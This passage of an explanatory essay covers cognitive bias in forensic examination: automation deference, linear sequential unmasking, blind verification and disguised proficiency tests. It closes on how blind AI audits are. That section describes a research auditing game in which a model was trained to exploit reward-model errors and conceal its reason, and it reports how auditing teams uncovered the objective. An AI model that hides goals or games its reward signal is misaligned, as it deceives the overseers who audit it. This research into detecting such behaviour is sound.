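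*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) comes closer to isolating deference. Its 129 participants, again members of the public, saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After the faces disappeared, participants recorded an answer, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, and could then change their own. They couldn't look at the faces again, so they couldn't find a new resemblance in them, although they may have reinterpreted what they remembered.

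The experimenters truthfully told participants that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its help raised their accuracy from 65% to 79%. But on the six pairs that the system got wrong, participants switched from a correct answer to the system's incorrect one in 138 of 774 cases. They did so in 33% of the cases where they had described their first answer as a guess, and in 7% of those where they had been definite.

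Anyone who copied the system every time would have scored 92%, so on average the participants relied on it too little. If the only aim is accuracy, deferring to an accurate machine makes sense. But organisations often employ a person to catch the machine's mistakes, and someone who copies every answer will catch none. Their agreement also adds no evidence beyond the machine's answer, so treating it as separate evidence counts the same information twice, as happens when a confession influences a fingerprint match.

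People might rely on a machine more when the evidence is hard to judge. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that they did when masks covered part of the faces. But Curley and colleagues found no significant difference between blurry and sharp videos in how much the super-recogniser's verdict affected accuracy.

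### Shuffled lists and hidden scores

The most direct remedy for a biasing list is to shuffle it and remove the scores. The Dutch national police already hide candidates' names from fingerprint examiners but still show the scores. Gibb and Riemen, one of whom manages the Dutch system, write that the force is considering both changes and that these changes need further research.

The experiment with the candidate lists gives some reason for caution about shuffling them. Examiners missed the right print more often when it was lower on the list, and shuffling would move many right prints down from first place. Shuffling would stop the software's ranking from directing examiners' attention, but they might still favour whichever print was at the top. They may search more evenly if they know the order is random, and a laboratory could test this before adopting the change.

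Hiding scores also deprives examiners of useful information. *Next Generation Identification system*, which reports the FBI Laboratory's tests of its own search software, found that the gap between the first and second candidates' scores was the best indicator that the first candidate was the right one.

Hiding a system's score while still showing its decision could make bias worse. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave people either a face recognition system's similarity score or only its yes-or-no decision. Both groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the decision were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

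Stewart and Kukucka suggest a compromise in which examiners record a conclusion before they see the scores, and document any later change. Participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment recorded an answer first, and many still abandoned correct answers. But every change was on record, so a reviewer could see which conclusions the machine had altered. A laboratory can also have the human and the machine work separately and combine their answers afterwards. Hua and colleagues cite research in which the combined answers were more accurate than either alone.

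Another proposal is to add foils, which are items known to be innocent, to the candidate list. Every face on an ordinary list belongs to a possible suspect, so a wrong choice may go unnoticed. Stewart and Kukucka suggest using similar-looking people who had died before the crime. An examiner who picks one of them has definitely made a mistake, and a laboratory could count these mistakes to estimate its error rate.

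### When the computer writes an explanation

Language models can give an examiner a written argument as well as an answer. In *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 118 real cases from an official Chinese library. They removed the original experts' analysis and conclusions and asked each model to write its own. Two senior forensic pathologists scored the reports from 1 to 5 against the official findings, without knowing which model had written each one.

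The models did not differ significantly in the accuracy of their conclusions, although DeepSeek-R1 scored higher for its reasoning than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of the models produced confabulations, including invented information such as a discussion of toxicology tests in a case whose file mentioned none. The researchers ran the tests in June 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models. The cases were also publicly available, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

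The study measured what the models wrote but not how it affected pathologists who read it. A written explanation could be more persuasive than a score, particularly if stories influence people more than numbers do. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* warns that AI-generated text can be coherent and professional while leaving out evidence or drawing unsupported inferences. Researchers could measure the effect on examiners by giving pathologists the same case file with drafts that reach different conclusions, assigned at random as the confidence scores were.

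## How do forensic laboratories control what an examiner sees, and when?

A laboratory can withhold a suspect's confession from a fingerprint examiner, but not the suspect's fingerprints, because the examiner needs them for the comparison. The examiner who wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield to the Madrid print had to look at Mayfield's print at some point, and doing so led him to misread the Madrid print. A laboratory can, however, control when an examiner sees the suspect's prints. The best-known procedure for this began in 2008 as a proposal for DNA analysis, and researchers have extended it twice since.

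### DNA first, suspect second

A DNA profile lists which genetic variants, called alleles, a person has at certain places in the genome. Everyone inherits two alleles at each place, so a stain from two people can show up to four, and a weak sample may fail to show some of them. The analyst has to decide which faint signals are real. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, a letter from eleven scientists and legal scholars, proposed that analysts make these decisions before they see a suspect's profile. The procedure has four steps:

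1. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample alone, listing its alleles, estimating how many people contributed to it and judging how likely it is that the test missed something. The written record states which alleles would include or exclude a person.
2. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA ought to be in the sample, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and updates the record to describe the unknown contributor.
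3. The laboratory calculates what share of the population would fit as that contributor.
4. Only then does the analyst see the suspects' profiles and check whether they fit.

An example with invented figures shows why the analyst does the calculation before seeing the suspect's profile. Suppose that at one location in the DNA, the sample clearly shows alleles 12, 14 and 15, with a faint signal at 17 that might be noise. The first three make up 40% of the alleles in the population, and 17 makes up another 10%. If the analyst treats the 17 as noise, a random person fits only if both of their alleles are 12, 14 or 15, and the probability of that is 0.4², or 16%. If the analyst counts the 17, the probability is 0.5², or 25%. An analyst who has already seen the suspect's profile may accept the faint signal if the suspect has a 17 and dismiss it if not. An analyst who did this would include 25%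 of random people, but would report a probability of 16% for those without a 17.

Krane and colleagues pointed out that laboratories already work in this order when they search a DNA database without a suspect, because they have nobody to compare the sample with until the search produces a name. They saw no reason why the method should be less useful when the police have a suspect.

### Limits on second thoughts

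The 2008 procedure let analysts change their first interpretation as often as they liked after seeing the suspect's profile, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. But a ban on all changes would leave some errors uncorrected, since a clear reference print can alert an examiner to a mistake. Their version, linear sequential unmasking (LSU), applies to any comparison between a trace from a crime scene and a sample from a known person. It is called "linear" because the examiner works from the evidence to the suspect, not the reverse.

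Under LSU, the examiner first studies only the trace and records each judgment with a confidence level. This could be a number, a phrase or a colour, such as green for a certain feature and red for a questionable one. The examiner then sees the reference material and makes the comparison. After that, the examiner may revise the first analysis only within limits the laboratory set in advance, and must document every revision.

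Dror and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could cap the share of judgments an examiner may change, or let examiners add features but not remove any. The limit could also depend on the examiner's confidence. An examiner can easily justify reconsidering a feature they marked as doubtful. If they were certain of a feature but change it after seeing the suspect's print, they have more to explain, and the laboratory could send the change to another examiner for blind review or forbid it. If the examiner first marked most features as doubtful, several examiners could assess the trace independently and agree on a reading before anyone sees the reference sample.

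These rules would have had different effects in the Mayfield case. The first examiner changed five of his seven original markings, far more than a strict cap would allow. A ban on removing features would have preserved all seven, but it wouldn't have stopped him from adding the five features he later charted that didn't exist on the true source's finger. He added most of these by reading Mayfield's clear print into blurred areas. A rule based on confidence would have depended on ratings he never made. No version of LSU would have removed the ten real similarities between the two men's fingers.

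### Decisions with nothing to compare

A pathologist who examines a body, or an investigator who searches a seized computer, often has no reference sample to hold back. In 2021 Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version of linear sequential unmasking, LSU-E, to cover such decisions. According to *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022), the earlier versions targeted bias, while LSU-E is also meant to reduce random disagreement between examiners by giving them the same information in the same order.

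LSU-E uses three criteria to choose the order in which examiners see information. Biasing power is how strongly a piece of information pushes the examiner towards a particular conclusion. Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on who interprets it. Relevance is how essential it is to the task. Examiners should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

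*Operation makalu air crash* illustrates the criteria with dentists identifying plane crash victims from their teeth. A dentist who hears that a missing passenger had a gap between the upper front teeth may be more likely to see one in the body, so the dentist should learn this after the examination. Photographs of the teeth are more objective than a chart filled in by hand, so the dentist should see them first. Records of the passenger's fillings and crowns are more relevant than a history of gum disease.

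### The Mayfield case on a worksheet

Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a worksheet. The user enters a piece of information and its source, such as an email from a prosecutor, and rates the information from 1 to 5 on each criterion. The worksheet reverses two of the scales, so that users rate subjectivity and irrelevance and low ratings are always desirable. Information with high ratings should reach the examiner late or not at all. The user then explains the ratings and records what the laboratory will do about the information.

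They demonstrate the method on the Mayfield case. The table applies their suggested general ratings for each type of information to what was available in that case.

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The print from the bag | 1 | 3 | 1 | Analyse and document it before anything else |
| Mayfield's fingerprints | 4 | 4 | 1 | Reveal them once that analysis is on record |
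| The ranked list from the database search | 4 | 4 | 3 | Shuffle the candidates and hold back ranks and scores |
| The first examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 | Keep it from the second examiner |
| Mayfield's background | 4 | 4 | 5 | Keep it from all examiners |

The print from the bag gets a middling 3 for subjectivity, but a poor print can get a 5. A high rating means that other information can easily change how an examiner reads the print, so the examiner should analyse it first. The rating doesn't mean that the print itself is biasing.

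The list of candidates from a database search takes the most work to control. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that a second analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates. As in Stewart and Kukucka's proposal, the main examiner would record a conclusion before seeing the software's scores and would have to document and justify any later change.

Withholding Mayfield's background would have helped less than the table implies. The examiners learned about it only after they had identified him, so withholding it could not have prevented the original error, though it might have made them more willing to reconsider.

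The ratings are informed judgments rather than measurements. The worksheet gives a colleague's opinion a 4 for biasing power, mostly because of studies on fingerprints and other comparisons. But *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (Thompson, 2018) describes an experiment in which 46 bloodstain examiners judged how 12 patterns had formed. Other scientific findings and information from the police investigation influenced the examiners, but a colleague's reported opinion did not. Quigley-McBride and colleagues expect ratings to vary between cases. They do not specify how high a rating must be to exclude an item completely, and they recommend that laboratories base any cut-off on experiments.

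### The case manager

Someone has to see all the information in a case to decide what the examiner should not see. In the case manager model, this is the job of a case manager, also called an information manager. The manager talks to the police, chooses which items to test and how, and gives the examiner only what each task requires. For example, the manager can tell the examiner that a print came from a curved bottle without mentioning that a suspect confessed.

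A laboratory can use both the case manager model and LSU. The case manager keeps irrelevant information from the examiner, while LSU delays relevant information that could bias the first reading. The case manager can also enforce LSU's sequence by releasing the reference sample only after the examiner has submitted the first analysis.

The arrangement depends on managers not revealing what they know. Krane and colleagues worried that a manager might do so inadvertently, and suggested that laboratories might eventually need a formal information barrier between the two roles. Managers can also be biased, because they know about the confession when they decide which items to test. The model therefore protects the interpretation of the evidence from bias, but not its selection.

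### Who uses these procedures, and what they cost

Thompson, who helped to write both the 2008 and the 2015 letters, led a project that interviewed 56 laboratory directors and section heads from 11 agencies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Several of their laboratories already controlled what examiners saw, and some had successfully introduced measures that others had dismissed as impractical. In some disciplines, laboratories also unexpectedly got through more cases, because examiners spent less time on irrelevant details. Thompson doesn't say how much time they saved.

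These laboratories were unusual, however. In a survey from the same period, 174 of the 488 members of the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors responded. Most respondents recognised contextual bias as a potential problem, but most had not introduced procedures such as sequential unmasking. Directors who cared about the issue may have been more likely to respond, so adoption may have been even lower than the survey suggests.

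Adoption has grown since then, but from a low base. Dror reports that the FBI Laboratory now emphasizes a linear approach more, partly because of the Inspector General's findings about the Mayfield case. Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a growing number of laboratories used LSU, but that few had published accounts others could learn from. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Costa Rica* (2025) describes a pilot in which that country's national forensic laboratory combined LSU with staff training and blind tests of its examiners' skill. The pilot covered only the section that examines questioned documents, such as disputed signatures, and the laboratory planned to extend it. The same article notes that very few laboratories have successfully introduced significant measures against bias.

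New Zealand's government laboratory wanted to control context in bloodstain analysis while disturbing its existing workflow as little as possible. *Contextual information management* (Osborne and Taylor, 2018) describes the laboratory's approach, which is a form of blind verification. The first examiner works as before, still exposed to all the case information, and a second examiner interprets the stains without that information or the first examiner's notes. A trial period went well enough for the laboratory to consider the same approach in other disciplines.

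### Do the procedures reduce bias?

Soon after the 2008 letter appeared, the biologist Jeffrey Wells objected that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, and that nobody would know whether the procedure had helped if laboratories adopted it. Krane and colleagues agreed that the field needed more research, but argued that it would be foolish to assume in the meantime that DNA analysts were immune to an effect psychologists had found in so many other people. They also pointed out that scientists in most fields use blind procedures when they interpret data subjectively.

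Brent Ostrum, another commentator, checked the studies they had cited as evidence of bias in forensic work. Several had tested students rather than qualified examiners. One had tested 180 mental health experts on insanity pleas and found no statistically significant bias. Ostrum accepted that the small experiments on fingerprint experts gave the concern some support, but noted that context had mostly shifted the experts' conclusions towards exclusion rather than a match.

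Studies such as those in Cooper and Meterko's review have since strengthened the evidence that case information can influence examiners, although they don't show how often it does. Wells's other point, that nobody would know whether the procedure had helped, still holds. To show that LSU reduces bias, researchers would need to randomly assign examiners to work with or without it on evidence whose source is known, then compare their errors. Neither the 2008 letter nor the 2015 one reports such an experiment. The pilots in New Zealand and Costa Rica mainly show that laboratories can run these procedures. When CSAFE publicised the 2022 worksheet, Quigley-McBride was still looking for laboratories to take part in "the initial testing of the tool".

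Adding foils, which are prints from innocent people, has better experimental support than LSU. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* (Quigley-McBride, 2020) reports two experiments in which novices compared fingerprints, and foils consistently reduced the effect of suggestive information. That result can't be applied to LSU, which changes when an examiner sees the suspect's print but doesn't add other people's prints.

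*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (2022) directly tested the order of information, with a discouraging result. Participants determined the manner of death, such as homicide or suicide, in cases of a single gunshot wound. They relied more on the circumstances than on the autopsy, whichever they saw first. Those who saw the autopsy first reached a conclusion from it, then changed that conclusion to fit the circumstances.

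Participants may have been right to change their minds, because a single gunshot wound often reveals little about who fired, and a manner-of-death decision is supposed to combine several kinds of information. The study suggests that order has little effect when the autopsy contributes almost nothing to the decision, and also when the autopsy is enough to decide the case. The study therefore doesn't refute LSU, but it does show that recording a first judgment won't necessarily protect it. The 2015 limits on revision address this problem, although they suit the marking of a fingerprint better than a decision that has to take in new facts.

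The case for LSU therefore rests mainly on an argument. Context can change how experts read ambiguous evidence, an examiner can't be influenced by something they haven't seen yet, and others can use the record to see what changed afterwards. This is a good reason to adopt a procedure that takes little effort before anyone has measured its benefits, but not to trust a particular result more. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert who had followed procedures to reduce bias. They regard this as an advantage, but the jurors' extra trust will have been misplaced if the procedures turn out to do little.

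### Objections from examiners and researchers

Many examiners say they can't do their job without context. For many comparisons, a case manager can meet this objection by passing on the details the examiner needs, such as how old the items are or where they have been.

*Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka* (Freeman and Strömmer, 2021) argues that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a pivotal starting point and that nobody should hide them from the pathologist at any stage. Its example is George Floyd, who died in 2020 after a police officer knelt on his neck. Before the autopsy, the pathologist declined to watch the widely seen video of the events, to avoid bias. The autopsy found fentanyl and heart disease but no obvious injury to the airway, so the physical findings alone could have led to the wrong explanation.

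Defenders of LSU can reply that it never withholds relevant information permanently. A pathologist could record the physical findings, then watch the video before deciding on the cause of death. Dror and Kukucka themselves used the Floyd case as an example of how sequencing could impede an investigation. The defenders' reply works if the video affects only how the pathologist interprets the findings. But if the pathologist would use the video to choose which tissues to examine, they have to see it earlier, because an autopsy is hard to repeat. The video is highly relevant, which favors showing it early, but also highly biasing, which favors showing it late.

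Freeman and Strömmer suggest adding a test for such cases. The investigator imagines the same events with different people, such as a large man kneeling on the neck of a slight woman in handcuffs, and asks whether the conclusion would change. If it would, the identities of the people involved are biasing the investigation. The test could help decide what information to withhold, although it relies on investigators predicting their own judgments accurately.

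Another objection is that whatever comes first can create a bias. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which students playing jurors gave a tentative verdict partway through a case. Those who first said "innocent" tended to acquit at the end, and those who first said "guilty" were more likely to convict. An examiner who records an early judgment, as LSU requires, might likewise become attached to it. The answer is that something has to come first, and committing to the crime-scene evidence is less dangerous than committing to the suspect. This answer is persuasive for fingerprints, where it's obvious which item is the evidence.

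Experts in other fields may disagree about which evidence to examine first. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of sexual abuse, given a video of the police interview with the child, a transcript of it and a statement from the suspect. Nineteen would read the transcript, then watch the video, then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the video first, then read the transcript, and also leave the suspect's statement until last. Those who started with the video considered it the most accurate record. Some of the others feared that seeing the child's emotions would bias them.

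Otgaar and colleagues think the LSU-E criteria favour the video. They cite research in which a child's sadness made the child seem more credible to the same degree in transcripts, audio and video, so starting with the transcript may offer little protection. Still, experienced experts can apply the same three criteria and choose different orders. Two-thirds of the psychologists did agree that the suspect's account should come after the evidence under assessment, which is the most important point for LSU.

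A small laboratory may not have anyone to spare as a case manager. Kunkler and Roy (2023), in *Reducing the impact of cognitive bias in decision making*, acknowledge that laboratory-wide protocols take time to introduce and can need considerable resources, and they describe steps that individual practitioners can take without such protocols. An examiner who works alone can analyse the trace before opening the file with the reference sample, and write down what they knew at each stage. In a laboratory with two examiners, each can screen the other's cases.

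The worksheet is less useful to an examiner working alone. By the time examiners rate a confession 5 for biasing power, they have already read it and can only report the exposure. Quigley-McBride and colleagues let examiners fill in the worksheet themselves, but intend it primarily for case managers and the staff who receive new cases. They can remove such information before it reaches the examiner.

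## When does a second examiner's agreement count as independent evidence?

Four people in turn matched the Madrid fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, and all of them were wrong. A second opinion usually makes a conclusion more credible, because two people are less likely to make the same mistake than one. But that depends on what the second person would have said if the first had been wrong. Once an examiner has declared a match, the value of a colleague's agreement is:

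value of agreement = p(colleague agrees | match is correct) / p(colleague agrees | match is wrong)

If a colleague agrees with everything, the two probabilities are equal. Their ratio is then 1, so the agreement adds no evidence for the first examiner's conclusion.

### Ordinary and blind verification

Crime laboratories call the second examination "verification". *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works at the Houston Forensic Science Center, a local government laboratory independent of the police. Its firearms examiners compare the microscopic marks that guns leave on bullets and on cartridge cases, the metal shells that hold the powder. They conclude that two items came from the same gun (an identification) or from different guns (an elimination), or that the marks are inconclusive. A second examiner then checks every comparison, usually knowing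 what the first one concluded. If the two disagree, they discuss the evidence until they reach a joint conclusion.

In blind verification, the laboratory hides the first conclusion from the second examiner. Houston does this in one case a month.

Ordinary verification can be useful because the second examiner may find a faint mark through the first's notes that they would have missed, or may notice that the notes don't support the conclusion. But checking that the marks in someone's notes exist is easier than deciding from scratch whether two bullets came from the same gun. In the Mayfield case, a colleague who checked only the ten real similarities would have found nothing wrong.

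### Disagreement in real firearms cases

*Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework* (Mattijssen, Witteman, Berger and Stoel, 2020) compared blind and non-blind verification in real casework. In the non-blind procedure, the second examiner could see the first one's interpretation and proposed conclusion (Mattijssen, Kerkhoff and colleagues, *Interpol review of forensic firearm examination 2019–2022*, 2023). In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, a review of tests of firearms examiners, Scurich and Albright (2026) call the 2020 paper the only empirical study of how verification affects firearms examinations.

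The examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence in 42.3% of the conclusions under the blind procedure and 12.5% under the non-blind one, according to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, which assists defence lawyers. Disagreement was therefore a little over three times as frequent when the second examiner was blind. The study's headline figure is larger because it compares odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

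blind: 0.423 / 0.577 = 0.73

non-blind: 0.125 / 0.875 = 0.14

The first figure is about five times the second.

Professional status, such as permission to testify in court, also had an effect. Knowing the first examiner's conclusion reduced disagreement more when that examiner had higher status than the second. The odds that an examiner's proposed conclusion became the final one were about 2.5 times higher for higher-status examiners.

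Scurich and Albright regard the effect of rank as clear evidence of bias. It suggests that some examiners deferred to senior colleagues, although senior examiners may also be right more often. Nobody knew the true answers in these cases, so the study can't show which procedure produced more correct conclusions. Comparing the two rates also assumes that the blind and non-blind cases were equally difficult, since hard cases cause disagreement under any procedure. Two examiners who disagree about the strength of the evidence may still both think that the same gun fired the bullets.

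The effect may not occur in every discipline. A colleague's reported opinion did not influence the bloodstain examiners in Thompson's experiment, possibly because an opinion on a form is easier to ignore than one from a senior colleague who works nearby.

Even so, the study is good evidence of how much weight to give agreement. If examiners who don't know each other's conclusions disagree about 42% of the time, a good deal of the agreement in ordinary verification probably comes from knowing the other examiner's conclusion. This holds even if the senior examiner is usually right, because a colleague who defers to a good examiner is repeating that examiner's judgment.

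### A false match that a colleague confirmed

Scurich and Albright call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective". Their main example comes from a 2023 proficiency test, in which a commercial provider sent laboratories samples with known answers. Examiners received bullets from a known gun and had to decide whether it had also fired any of four other bullets. It had fired none of them. One of the four came from a different type of gun and was easy to rule out. The other three came from a single gun that was harder to distinguish from the known one.

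On those three bullets, 19% of the answers were false matches, 32% were correct eliminations and 48% were inconclusive. Of the conclusive answers, 37% were wrong. Error rates on this provider's firearms tests are usually 1% or less.

The examiners' professional association ruled out a mix-up of samples. Some participants had assumed that the test must contain a match. One participant who had declared a false match said that a qualified colleague had verified it "independently, but not blinded", and had agreed "without any further discussion".

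The same failure occurred in a real case in Rhode Island. Three examiners concluded that one gun had fired two cartridge cases, but this was impossible because the marks on one had rounded corners and those on the other had square ones. An outside expert found the error. An article in Scientific American argues that the examiners had concentrated on the few marks that lined up, and that non-blind verification made the problem worse.

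Scurich and Albright argue that a verifier who knows the first conclusion tends to confirm it, even when it is wrong. They add that later readers of the report then believe two people reached the conclusion separately, and trust it more than if no one had verified it.

The second part is persuasive, but these examples can't show how often verifiers confirm errors. In the casework study, examiners who knew the first conclusion still disagreed with it one time in eight, and some of those disagreements may have prevented a mistake. Non-blind verification is therefore worse than none only if the misplaced trust does more harm than the corrections prevent. A laboratory can reduce that harm by stating what the second examiner knew. Dror reports that an Oregon court went further in April 2024 and barred prosecutors from telling the jury that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's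 conclusions, because the second examiner had known them beforehand.

The 2023 test is a poor guide to how often examiners make mistakes in casework. The bullets varied from one test kit to another, even though the same guns had fired them. One laboratory bought two kits and judged that only one had marks that supported a definite answer. But the usual error rate of 1% or less is no better, because the provider's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier.

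### How one mistake becomes three pieces of evidence

Verification is one example of a broader problem, in which people who are supposed to check each other influence each other instead. Dror illustrates this with a case in which an eyewitness identifies a suspect. A DNA analyst hears about this and concludes that an ambiguous mixture includes the suspect's DNA. A fingerprint examiner then compares the suspect's prints with a blurred mark.

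If the fingerprint examiner has heard only about the eyewitness, this is a bias cascade, because the same information has reached both examinations. If the examiner has also heard about the DNA result, it is a bias snowball. The examiner now seems to have two reasons to expect a match, although the eyewitness account helped to produce the DNA result.

If an eyewitness's identification influenced the DNA and fingerprint examiners, jurors who treat the three as separate evidence are counting the eyewitness more than once. If the eyewitness picked the wrong person, all three could be wrong for the same reason. The same problem arises when a confession influences a fingerprint match.

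Dror also describes prosecutors who, after an expert has reached a conclusion, ask the expert to reconsider it or reword the report to fit the rest of the case. The first conclusion can also come from a computer. When the US database of ballistic images finds a possible link between two crimes, its output includes the statement that the lead "must be confirmed by a trained firearms examiner". Scurich and Albright find it hard to imagine anything more suggestive. The examiner who receives the lead is in effect verifying the computer's conclusion without being blind to it.

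Hiding the first examiner's conclusion from the second isn't enough to make their agreement independent. Suppose the second examiner doesn't know the conclusion but, like the first, has read about the suspect's confession. In Dror's terms, hiding the conclusion stops the snowball but not the cascade. The two examiners may still agree because the confession influenced both of them, so a blind verification should also withhold task-irrelevant information.

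Experiments show that context can change an examiner's conclusion, but Dror acknowledges that researchers have mostly studied each stage of a case separately. Nobody has measured how much bias typically accumulates between a first suspicion and a verdict.

### Test cases disguised as real ones

Verification can reveal that two examiners disagree, but not which is right. A laboratory needs cases with known answers to determine that. In blind proficiency testing, staff add mock cases to the normal workflow so that examiners treat them like any other case.

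Houston's crime laboratory began blind testing in firearms in December 2015 and now runs such tests in six disciplines, according to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*. A separate quality division prepares the test cases. Its staff fire guns that the police are about to destroy, guns that belong to laboratory employees, or guns from the reference collection, then package the bullets and cartridge cases as the police would. If a test involves several guns, they mark each item with an ultraviolet pen to record which gun it came from. They deliberately make many comparisons hard, for example by using two guns of the same type.

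By June 2021, examiners had completed 51 mock cases. They made no false matches or false eliminations, but often gave no definite answer. The table compares their results with those for the three difficult bullets in the 2023 test.

| Test | True answer | Match | Elimination | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston, 386 comparisons | Same gun | 69% | 0% | 31% |
| Houston, 143 comparisons | Different guns | 0% | 26% | 74% |
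| 2023 test, 840 answers | Different guns | 19% | 32% | 48% |

The Houston examiners seem to have avoided false matches partly by being cautious. They eliminated a bullet only when its general features, such as the number and direction of the grooves, showed that a different type of gun had fired it. When two guns of the same type had fired the bullets, the examiners always answered "inconclusive", whereas many participants in the 2023 test gave a definite answer and were wrong.

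Finding no false matches in 143 comparisons is reassuring, but it does not prove that the false-match rate is zero. If the true rate were 2% and each comparison were independent, a laboratory would still see no false matches in about one of every twenty sets of 143 comparisons. The uncertainty is larger in practice because the comparisons came from only 51 cases.

The Netherlands Forensic Institute has also used disguised tests. *Design and results of an exploratory double blind testing program* (Kerkhof, Stoel and colleagues, 2015) describes the first series, in which outside parties submitted ten tests as regular cases. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (2018) reports 53 conclusions from a later series, all of which supported the true answer.

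None of this shows whether verification works. Every result in Houston was the joint conclusion of two examiners, and they agreed from the start in nearly all the mock cases. Because no false match emerged, we can't tell whether a second examiner would have caught one. A laboratory could test this by planting mock cases in which the first examiner's conclusion is already wrong, then comparing how often blind and non-blind verifiers notice the error.

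### When examiners spot the test

The Houston examiners sometimes knew they were being tested, although Neuman and colleagues wrote that they did not. A follow-up study, *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), found that three of the 11 examiners had recognised mock samples, according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026). The Hawthorne effect is people's tendency to behave differently when they know they are being observed. One examiner noticed that a gun smelled too old for a recent crime. The laboratory gave a gift card to anyone who spotted a test, while anyone who mistook a real case for a test had to pay the director a dollar.

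When examiners realised they were working on a test, they were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". Scurich, who led the follow-up, considers this direct proof that examiners behave differently in tests, where "inconclusive" is a safe answer. If he is right, studies in which examiners know they are being tested may miss errors they would make in casework.

The evidence is weak, however, because it comes from a few examiners in one laboratory, and the samples they recognised as tests may have been odd in ways that also made them harder to judge. Other firearms researchers dispute the findings, and the journal that published the study has begun investigating concerns about it. Peter Stout, the laboratory's director, thinks something does change when examiners know they are being tested, but cautions that the results may not apply to the roughly 900 firearms examiners in the United States.

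### Limits of a blind second examination

Blind verification takes more work. The second examiner has to start again without the first one's notes, and somebody else has to keep those notes hidden. It also produces more disagreements to resolve, more than three times as many if other laboratories have the same rates as the one in the casework study.

The way a laboratory resolves those disagreements can undo the benefit of blinding, because a junior examiner who reached an independent conclusion may give it up when a senior colleague objects. Examiners can also discard a correct answer after discussion even when seniority plays no part. In one of Houston's mock cases, the first examiner found the comparison of two distorted bullets inconclusive and the second matched them. After discussion, they reported "inconclusive", which their manager considered reasonable given the state of the bullets,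 although the same gun had fired both. If a laboratory records each examiner's conclusion before they talk, as linear sequential unmasking does for a single examiner's first judgment, a later reader can at least see that they disagreed.

A second examiner can sometimes guess the first examiner's conclusion even when it is hidden. If a laboratory sends only matches for verification, the request itself reveals the conclusion, so the laboratory needs to send eliminations and inconclusive results as well. In a small laboratory, the second examiner may already have heard colleagues discussing the case.

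Sometimes the biasing information is part of the evidence. For example, a pathologist can't perform an autopsy without seeing the dead person's race. Dror suggests blinding part of the work by asking a pathologist who hasn't seen the body to judge from X-rays or scans whether the injuries are consistent with a fall.

Two examiners can also make the same mistake without influencing each other. The ten real similarities between Mayfield's print and the one from Madrid could have misled a blind examiner too, especially one with the same training. And a second examiner can only assess the evidence they receive, so a blind colleague who is given a selection of files from a seized computer can't correct for what the first examiner missed.

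## How blind are today's audits of AI systems?

AI researchers usually call an audit blind if nobody has told the auditors what the flaw is. A forensic scientist would also ask what else the auditors had heard. An auditor can be blind to any of four things without being blind to the others: what the flaw is, whether there is one, what result the client wants, and what other auditors have found.

Crime laboratories have the same four problems. For example, some participants in the 2023 firearms test assumed that the bullets must include a match. In an AI audit, the client is usually the developer, which wants a clean result before a release. In a research game, the pressure can go the other way, because the inventors of an auditing tool want it to find something.

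### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known auditing game is the one that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025, using the model that put chocolate in its recipes. Marks's team planted the model's hidden objective in two stages, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe. First, they trained it on text that included fabricated documents about a fictional Oxford study, which supposedly catalogued the errors that all reward models share. Some of these errors were harmless, like the preference for chocolate, but one was an aversion to recommending that users visit a doctor. Second, they trained the model to exploit most of the errors and hide the reason. To win, a team had to discover that the model was trying to please reward models, not just list its odd habits.

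The organisers told the four teams neither the objective nor how they had trained the model, and asked them to look for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three teams had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. All three found the objective, using SAEs, prompts designed to trick the model, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find the objective.

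The training data probably made the difference. It contained the invented study, so a team that searched for the right phrase could read an explanation of the strange habits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also write that earlier successes with this model depended on access to that data. But only one team worked without the data, and it had no access to the weights either, so we can't separate the two effects or rule out that this team was less skilled or less lucky.

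The organisers hid the flaw well, but the teams had good reason to think there was one, so a team that found nothing for a day would know to keep looking. An auditor who has found nothing in a commercial model has to decide whether to stop. The game also had no outside client waiting for a clean result, and the organisers could check each answer against the flaw they had hidden, so nobody had to treat agreement between teams as evidence.

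### Innocent models among the suspects

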